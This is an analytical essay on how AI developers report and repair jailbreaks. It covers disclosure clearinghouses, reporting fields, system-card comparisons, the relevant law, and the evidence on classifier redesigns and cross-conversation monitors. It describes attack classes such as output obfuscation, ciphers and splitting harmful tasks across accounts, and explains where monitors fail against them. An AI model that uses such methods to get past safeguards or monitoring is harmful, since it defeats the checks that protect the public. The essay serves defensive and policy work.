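Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to accept jailbreak reports all year round from people whose identity it has checked, and to grade them by a common standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. Developers would jointly fund rewards for the reports. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

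A clearinghouse could become a target, a problem that Longpre and colleagues raise and that FLARE-AI avoids by not storing reports centrally. A clearinghouse that grades and retests attacks can't avoid it so easily, because it has to store working examples at least for a while. CERT/CC has long accepted a similar risk, but a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the patch, whereas an old jailbreak may still be a good starting point for a new one. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting the working examples after each retest and keeping only the attack class and the statistics.

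### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The largest developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including jailbreaks. The companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design tests.

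Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum reported that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It planned to bring in other leading developers and was still exploring how to share information with governments.

Sharing among the six member companies is the easiest way to pass on a method or a working example, because the recipients are few and can use it to make repairs. But SpaceXAI isn't a member, and its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison. A jailbreak shared only among members may therefore keep working against the most vulnerable models.

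The Forum hasn't said how many jailbreaks its members have exchanged or how many repairs followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish the extent of the sharing. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a yearly count of jailbreaks shared and the typical time from warning to repair, and outsiders could use these figures to judge whether the private channel justifies publishing less.

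## What a report of remaining attacks should contain

Whether a report of remaining attacks is adequate depends on the decision its reader has to make. A yearly count of shared jailbreaks, for example, would help outsiders judge the Frontier Model Forum, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to let a model read patient records. A developer about to release a model has to decide whether the risk from the remaining attacks is acceptable. A customer needs to know which of them could succeed in its own product, and engineers at another company need to know whether their models might fail for the same reason. A single refusal rate is little use for any of these decisions, though it is a good way to check whether a new model resists an old set of prompts better than its predecessor.

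### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post from February 2025, gives developers five steps that lead up to a release decision:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.
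3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, existing test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why. Outsiders should be able to criticise this justification, and the developer may publish a redacted version.

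Many companies have a usage policy that forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model. As a first step, AISI suggests turning this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent customers from doing so. Unlike a rule for customers, this requirement can be tested.

The AI Security Institute also released a template of concrete questions for developers to answer as they work through the five steps. The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes the template as lightweight and says it is meant to make evaluations more standardised and rigorous. However, the steps concern the safeguards as a whole, so a developer could follow all five and still describe a remaining attack in one vague sentence.

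### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

The fifth step is difficult because red-teamers measure hours and prompts, while the decision is about harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how an imaginary developer could estimate harm from those measurements.

The developer gives testers a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent a path to serious harm. For each tester, it plots the time spent evading the safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. Answers are graded from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Testers keep their accounts throughout, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, they are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time needed to get a new account,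 which a separate team measures. The same adjustment would be useful in tests like AISI's work on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which used accounts exempt from bans.

The developer then puts the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of people who attempt the attack each year, D is the damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards leave the attacker's path unchanged but make it slower:

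p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Here Q is the number of requests per day that an attacker would make without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI model at all. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model contains the curve for the unguarded one, which must be a misprint.)

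Suppose an attack requires 60 answers from a model, and an attacker can get two a day when the model has no safeguards. Only people who get all 60 answers can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. Twenty people try each year. If 40% of them would persist for the 30 days this takes, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. If safeguards add a day per answer, the attack takes 90 days. If only 5% would persist that long, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year.

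If someone finds a universal jailbreak that takes three days to learn and no extra time to reuse, the attack takes 33 days. Perhaps 38% of attackers would persist that long, and the number would rise to 0.76, so this one remaining attack would remove nearly all the protection. If the jailbreak also halved the value of each answer, the attacker would need 120 answers and 63 days. Perhaps 15% would persist that long, and the number would be 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer needs to know both how long an attack takes and how much of the model's ability it preserves.

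The safety case itself is a set of nested claims. The top claim is that the guarded model doesn't raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold, and it depends on three others:

- The model can add to this risk only by helping novices along one particular path.
- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, that help keeps the risk below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

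Remaining attacks mainly affect the second claim. The imaginary developer continues red-teaming after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and corrects the deployment within a month if it expects the risk to cross the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to do the work. FedRAMP makes cloud providers label a flaw "accepted" after 192 days, which would have been too long to wait in this example.

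Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and many of the claims in their case rest on expert judgement. The method works much better for harms that require weeks of questions than for harms that require only a few questions. Their case also covers only novices with less than $30,000. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes well-resourced attackers, so a similar case could support only part of the argument for releasing Astra.

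### Nine fields for each attack class

If a remaining attack has to fit into an argument of this kind, its entry needs the following fields:

| Field | What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The attack class and what the defence fails to detect | Judge whether one repair would stop the whole class |
| Threat model | The assumed attackers, with their access, skill, time and money | Estimate how many people could use the attack |
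| Defence version and date | The model, safeguards and settings, and when the test took place | Check that the result applies to the product in use |
| Attempts and successes | Both counts, and what counted as a success | Calculate the rate and its uncertainty |
| Effort | Hours, queries or money needed to find the attack and, separately, to reuse it | Estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down |
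| Ability retained | The model's score under the attack and its normal score, on realistic tasks | Judge how useful the answers would be |
| Severity | The grade, the scale, and the tools used for comparison | Estimate the damage |
| State of repair | Open, repaired and retested, repaired but not retested, or accepted, with dates | Check whether the developer is acting fast enough |
| Withheld details | What kind of detail is missing, why, and who has seen it | Distinguish deliberate gaps from missing evidence |

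A report should specify the version of the defences tested, because the model name alone may not identify it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that one of the model's safeguards, which prevents customers from editing earlier parts of Claude's context, covers only API accounts created on or after 31 August, so two customers can use the same model on the same day with different defences.

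Even a precise success rate can mislead if the entry doesn't identify the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on prompt injections from Gray Swan, with up to 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI reported a success rate of 27.0% and Anthropic reported 20.0%. Both figures could be correct, because the two companies used different selections of attacks.

For an open-weight model, the entry should identify the published weights and any classifier that comes with them, and report results with and without that classifier. The entry can mark an attack as "repaired" only for a new release, because the attack still works on copies people have already downloaded.

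### GPT-6 Astra's remaining 8.5%

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and the obvious question is what the other 8.5% have in common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks the jailbreak results down by the kind of harm requested:

| Kind of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused | Astra's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6% to 98.7% |
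| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5% to 96.8% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9% to 99.5% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |

Astra's weakest result is in cybersecurity, the only domain in which OpenAI rates its abilities as Critical, but the table doesn't show why the successful attacks worked. They might all depend on one weakness, which a single fix could remove, or on a dozen unrelated ones.

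The width of the cyber interval implies a test set of roughly 330 to 400 prompts, so the 8.5% represents about 30 successful attacks. One person could read and sort that many in a day or two. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so they are a better test of whether Astra's training works on unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI gives one failure rate for the whole set, but it could also publish a simpler breakdown with a separate rate for each half. If all the failures were in the unfamiliar half, the rate would be 17% there and zero in the other half.

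The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI's attackers designed these prompts to break earlier models. OpenAI tested the model without classifiers or monitoring, so the 8.5% isn't the product's failure rate. The card separately reports that 8.5% of Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts, with safeguards on.

A short passage about automated red-teaming of the model together with its safeguards is more relevant to Astra's customers. Old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and continues to test them. These jailbreaks are the attacks that most need their own entries, but OpenAI doesn't report how many it found, which classes they belonged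 to or how often they worked.

The entry should also explain what counted as a success. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio, an outside group that tests biological safeguards, thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the figure was 97% to 98%, even though the model had no other safeguards and faced deliberate jailbreaks. The gap may partly reflect different definitions of success, because SecureBio drew up its own list of requests to refuse. SecureBio has also noted that the answers that aren't refusals can vary a lot in how risky they are.

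### Two system cards compared

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after Astra. The table compares the Astra card with the passage on cyber safeguards in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. A summary is much shorter than a full card, so a gap in the last column doesn't mean Anthropic published nothing on the subject, but many customers will read only the summary.

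| Field | GPT-6 Astra, full card | Claude Opus 5.5, summary of cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Jailbreak results by kind of harm, not by attack class | No attack classes |
| Threat model | Small and well-resourced attackers, with three catastrophic cyber scenarios | None |
| Defence version and date | Some tests on the model alone, others with its safeguards | Same policy as Opus 5, and about as robust as Fable 5.1 |
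| Attempts and successes | Refusal rates with intervals, but no counts for the new jailbreaks | None |
| Effort | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated red-teaming, but no figure for any single attack | None |
| Ability retained | Part of how OpenAI judges severity, but no figures | None |
| Severity | Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | No evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak |
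| State of repair | Mitigations in place for new jailbreaks, with testing still under way | A wider safety margin for now |
| Withheld details | An internal report includes details that might help attackers | None |

The Astra card is much more informative about how OpenAI tested the model than about what the tests found. For instance, the 200,000 GPU-hours measure part of the search effort. They don't show how much effort an attacker would need to find one of the jailbreaks, especially since OpenAI's attackers could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies.

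Both companies describe severity by reporting that no jailbreak of a certain severity was found. In Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, "critical" is the highest of five levels. If the word has the same meaning in the summary, testers could still have found several jailbreaks one level down. OpenAI requires a jailbreak to unlock something its policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. It doesn't say how much ability has to remain, so readers can't tell how close the failed attempts came. A developer could avoid this problem by reporting the most severe jailbreak it found.

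Some of the missing details may be in other documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, and another of the company's risk reports has a section on Anthropic's evidence about how available universal jailbreaks are and how it fixes them. Splitting the evidence is fine as long as the system card entry points to the right page.

Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 gave counts for prompt injections, so publishing them is possible. The same kind of counts for jailbreaks could also be useful to customers.

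### What the law requires

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly build on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Because the companies write these frameworks themselves, such laws partly hold each company to its own promises.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for the most evidence. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. By the time developers put a model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the safeguards and their limitations and justifies the release. This report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.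 The public gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, offers a sample framework with headings for model reports, updates and public documentation.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This redaction requirement closely resembles the last of the nine fields.

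New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to the California law. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, developers will have to publish a safety framework, which they may redact, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. In California, at least, a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause serious harm doesn't count as such an incident.

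None of these rules requires results by attack class. A developer could probably meet the public requirements of all three without publishing a success rate for any remaining attack. The EU's AI Office is in the best position to ask for more because it receives the unredacted report.

### Whether fixed fields encourage box-ticking

A developer could fill in all nine fields and still mislead its readers. It could merge a weak attack class with four strong ones, report the hours everyone spent instead of the hours the successful attacker spent, and grade its own jailbreaks as minor. Staff might also focus on completing the form instead of looking for new attacks. These risks grow if someone turns the fields into a score. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. This is a reasonable way to compare long documents, but a company that knows the weights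 can write its framework to score well.

A report without fixed fields allows all the same tricks and makes them harder to notice. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card had included a field for whether each attack had been fixed, OpenAI would have had to write "not retested" next to AISI's jailbreak. Outsiders can also check specific entries, for example by comparing the counts with the developer's logs or by repeating an attack on the stated version, but they can't check a general claim like "our safeguards are robust".

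Fixed fields therefore seem worth having, provided that developers can write "unknown" without being penalised. But they don't ensure that anyone looks for attacks. A company that never tests disguised answers will have no entry for them, and its report will look better than that of a competitor who tested and found a problem. So a report should also list the classes of attack that testers tried without success, with the effort they spent, and the classes that nobody tested.

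### An entry for output obfuscation

Output obfuscation is one of the best-documented attack classes. The entry below uses the figures Cunningham and colleagues published for Anthropic's older classifier system.

| Field | Entry | Can outsiders fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The model disguises its answer, and a classifier that reads only the answer misses the meaning | Yes |
| Threat model | Bounty participants asking eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Partly: these are the testers, not the attackers the defence has to stop |
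| Defence version and date | Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Partly: the design, without an exact version or date |
| Attempts and successes | Blank | No: the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries cover all classes |
| Effort | Blank | No: the average of 27 hours per universal jailbreak also covers all classes |
| Ability retained | 44% and 66% of normal accuracy on hard science questions, for two attacks on Claude Opus 4 | Partly: both attacks also split up the request |
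| Severity | Blank | No: Anthropic's draft scale covers only cybersecurity |
| State of repair | Anthropic added a classifier that reads the answer alongside the request, and later a probe | Partly: the bounty results for the new systems combine all classes |
| Withheld details | Blank | No: outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has counts for each class |

Of the nine fields, only the description is complete. Four are partly filled and four are blank, even though Anthropic has published more about this class of attack than most developers have published about any class.

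The company could probably fill two of the blanks from its own records by checking which of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities relied on a disguised answer and how long those took to find. Publishing the result would help attackers very little, since the class of attack and its general method are already public. The evasion rates that Zhu and colleagues published for ciphers come from tests on later models, so they can't fill these blanks and need a separate entry.

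## How disclosed weaknesses steer later research

One reason to publish an entry like the one for output obfuscation is that researchers may then work on a repair. This is plausible, and some repairs have followed the disclosure of a weakness. But researchers publish attacks and defences so often that almost any new defence comes a few months after some disclosure. Showing that publication directed the research therefore requires evidence that the researchers would otherwise have done something else.

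### Evidence of cause

The most direct evidence that a disclosed weakness led to a later defence is a statement from the defence's developers that they built it for that reason. Dates can rule out a link, because a finding can't explain a project that began before it. A defence that supplies exactly the information the old one lacked is also more likely to be a response to the weakness than one that is just better in general.

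None of this separates the effects of publication from those of private reporting. If a tester tells a developer about an attack in confidence and the developer fixes it, publication didn't cause the repair.

Researchers could measure how disclosing a weakness affects a whole field by counting papers about it before and after the disclosure, then comparing the change with that for a similar weakness that nobody had publicised. Suppose papers on the first weakness rise from 4 to 12 in half a year, while papers on the second rise from 5 to 10. Papers on the second doubled without a disclosure, so papers on the first might have doubled to about 8 anyway, and the disclosure would explain perhaps 4 of the 12. This comparison could still mislead, because people tend to disclose weaknesses that are already attracting attention.

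### The redesign of Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented case is the redesign of Constitutional Classifiers, which began with private testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers' attacks on early versions. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers did not detect. Anthropic says this discovery "prompted" it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching one example.

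That is a direct statement of cause, but the report it credits was confidential. Anthropic had already responded to the jailbreak by the time it became public in September 2025. The post also doesn't name the new architecture. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues described a redesign that fits the post, and thanked both institutes for testing versions of it. It is probably the same architecture, though neither document confirms this.

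The old system's separate classifiers couldn't connect a disguised answer with the request that explained it. The exchange classifier can, because it reads the request first and then checks the answer as the model writes it. It should also help against reconstruction, because when the model puts the fragments of a request back together, the result often resembles a cipher, and the classifiers had already learned to block ciphers.

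The old output classifier was a small model. The exchange classifier was larger and had to read every answer, so the safeguards now took about 50% more computing. The next redesign dealt with that cost. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier is about a third the size of the second, which sees only about 10% of traffic. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check and not to a refusal, so the small classifier can afford to be overcautious. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about

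1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The total cost fell by more, to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's. But an updated large classifier would have cut it to a third without any cascade.

The first stage now accounted for most of the computation, so it was the obvious place to make further reductions. A probe needs very little computation because it reads activations that the main model has already produced. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

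The probe also improved security. A probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do, so each catches some attacks that the other misses. For suspicious exchanges, the final system combines both scores and gives the probe slightly more weight (55%).

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
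| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A newly found attack therefore explains only the first of the three changes. The other two, the cascade and the probe, reduced computation enough to make the repair practical. Anthropic might have wanted classifiers that needed less computation anyway, because the demands of its original system had already limited where the company could use it.

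Only one of Anthropic's suggestions for future work, training models to resist obfuscation, concerns one of the two named classes of attack. Anthropic also suggests using the classifiers' signals while the model is choosing its words, generating better training data through automated red-teaming, and writing examples that show classifiers where the boundary of forbidden content lies. The paper adds training data that looks more like real traffic. The suggestion of automated red-teaming may come partly from the work of the government testers, who by September 2025 had built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

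### Joint testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's work with the same two institutes provides clearer evidence that reporting a weakness can get it fixed. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two software flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

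CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. A Common Criteria evaluator relying on judgement alone might have classed the flaws as residual and stopped there. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, led to a series of changes. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI reported some settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, so OpenAI changed the product's configuration. AISI also found universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring models, and OpenAI used these to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement.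 By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it triggered so many flags while searching that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user.

A one-day repair is hard to explain except as a response to the report, so these repairs are good evidence that developers fix what skilled testers show them. But the repairs were to one company's products, and OpenAI described them publicly only afterwards and in general terms. Nobody outside the collaboration could have acted on the findings at the time, so the repairs are weak evidence that publication directs research.

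### The turn to monitoring across conversations

Public disclosure seems more likely to have caused the recent work on monitoring many conversations together. AISI recommended such monitoring on 17 February 2026, when it disclosed Boundary Point Jailbreaking. In May, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' conversations with its most capable models so that its systems could analyse them together. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

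However, most of this work has precedents. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested defences that follow a user from one session to the next. Davis Brown was the lead author of both that paper and the one from May 2026. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), by researchers at AISI and Oxford, called for more research on defences that consider several data points together. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which appears to date from 2025, also lists monitoring that goes beyond single interactions.

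The stated reasons for this work don't include AISI's disclosure either. Brown and colleagues cite a real espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the 30-day rule by mentioning espionage, extortion and attackers who send hundreds of variations of a prompt. Companies and researchers don't always list every influence, though, and Anthropic certainly knew about AISI's attack, since it had worked on defences against it. The disclosure may have made this work more urgent, but it can't have started it.

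The jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are not evidence that publication helped attackers, because AISI found both itself and had its technique before it published anything. CNAS cites the two jailbreaks as examples of a new era of easier jailbreak discovery, which it says AISI's technique began.

### How well the new monitors work

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that scores each request for suspiciousness, then groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity tasks in simulated traffic with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of benign conversations. At the same false alarm rate, the best ordinary monitor caught 55%.

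The improvement is useful, but the monitor's false alarms are a serious problem. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means interrupting about 400 benign ones. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller share of attacks, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the researchers added more benign traffic. Anthropic's final classifier system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, though the tests aren't directly comparable.

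Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found it could put parts of the same attack into different groups, which delayed review. Brown and colleagues redesigned the monitor to compare each request with several groups. The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of a jailbreak across accounts.

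*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a record of what each user has obtained, regardless of the reasons the user gives. Experts first list the components of known kinds of attack. The system marks which components each session produced and adds them permanently to the user's record, so an attacker can't dilute it with harmless sessions. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

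The threat Isak and Dressman describe seems real. In 1,080 runs on nine models, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one request and 37.4% when its parts were in separate sessions. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not noticeably more vulnerable when the task was divided. But the method covers only attacks whose components experts have already listed, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one account.

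*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose three accounts each ask a harmless question, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. The accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the service sees exactly the same traffic in both cases, no analysis of that traffic can tell which is true.

Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks. Each policy had to block no more than 1% of benign requests for the information the attacker needed, and no more than 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time. They conclude that developers need something besides better analysis of requests, such as more reliable ways to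 link accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

All three papers study attackers who divide a task into innocent-looking parts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that AISI disclosed, instead involves many blocked requests, which are hard to hide, at least in a single account. Monitoring across conversations may therefore work much better against it, but none of the three papers measures this.

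Monitoring also depends on customers' willingness to let someone store their conversations. Many companies in regulated industries found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a revised design that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the alerts. The announcement doesn't explain whether the system can still compare activity across companies, which would matter if an attacker had stolen credentials from several of them.

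### Research that concentrates on named attacks

Researchers can easily train and test defences on an attack class once it has a name and a set of examples. They can't do this for a class nobody has described, so a defence may keep improving on published tests without getting better at stopping new kinds of attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) tests a detector on 5,856 jailbreak conversations from seven categories. Its authors wrote extra examples for categories that existing collections covered poorly, and they note that no single collection covers all known strategies. A good score would show only that the detector recognises those seven categories.

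A defence can also rely on an assumption about what attacks look like. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. This method works only if attacks look increasingly harmful as they proceed. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 306 of these (about 12%) and 523 of the other 3,474 (about 15%).

Earlier research on protecting image classifiers from tiny changes to pictures provides a historical comparison. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a picture x and may add a change δ, as long as its size stays within a small limit:

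‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The score is how often the classifier mislabels the altered input, x + δ. These rules made defences easy to compare, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real system in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice. The most common example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who send spam or illegally stream boxing matches make large, obvious changes to get past filters.

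Research on jailbreaks has a better starting point. Testers used reconstruction and output obfuscation to get past the kind of safeguard that protects real products, so these attacks clearly matter. But this research could also drift away from real attacks if researchers keep using test sets of disguised answers after attackers have moved on. Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from a realistic attacker and asking what that person would do. Developers can also test a classifier on a class of attack left out of its training. If it blocks 95% of attacks from the six classes it was trained on but only 30% from a seventh, the 95% figure is a poor guide to how it will handle the next new class.

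### Costly attacks and confidential findings

Researchers may neglect an attack that is reported to be expensive or to damage the model's answers. This can be a sensible use of limited time, but these drawbacks may shrink with better models. The jailbreak tax, which is the drop in answer quality caused by a jailbreak, has shrunk in this way.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI similarly says it is less concerned about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost rises exponentially.

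Whether the cost really rises exponentially depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, and the attacker's jailbreaks work 90% of the time at each step. An attacker who can simply repeat a refused step needs about 100 ÷ 0.9, or 111 tries, so the cost rises only in proportion to the number of steps. An attacker who has to start again after every refusal needs, on average,

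(0.9⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 376,000 tries.

Account bans can push an attacker from the first situation towards the second. But if a more capable model can do the same work in 10 steps, the averages are only 11 and 19 tries. Researchers who had ignored these jailbreaks because they took so many tries would then have no defence ready.

Confidential findings can guide only the work of people who know about them, and even those people may not act. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests many of their models before release, but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for repairs. Outsiders have to rely on public evidence. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a member of AISI's red team says this makes the subject hard to follow, because system cards, academic papers and social media posts suggest different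 conclusions.

An organisation that sees confidential findings can direct other people's research without publishing the attacks. UK AISI says it does this partly through grants and "problem books", which set out concrete research challenges for academics, non-profits and companies. CNAS proposes monthly meetings at which CAISI, the National Security Agency and developers would review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Academics would benefit from these meetings only if someone passed on the conclusions.

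Grant records could also help settle how much publishing a weakness affects later research. A funder could compare the proposals it received on a topic in the months before and after a disclosure, and ask applicants when they began the work, to separate new projects from those already under way.
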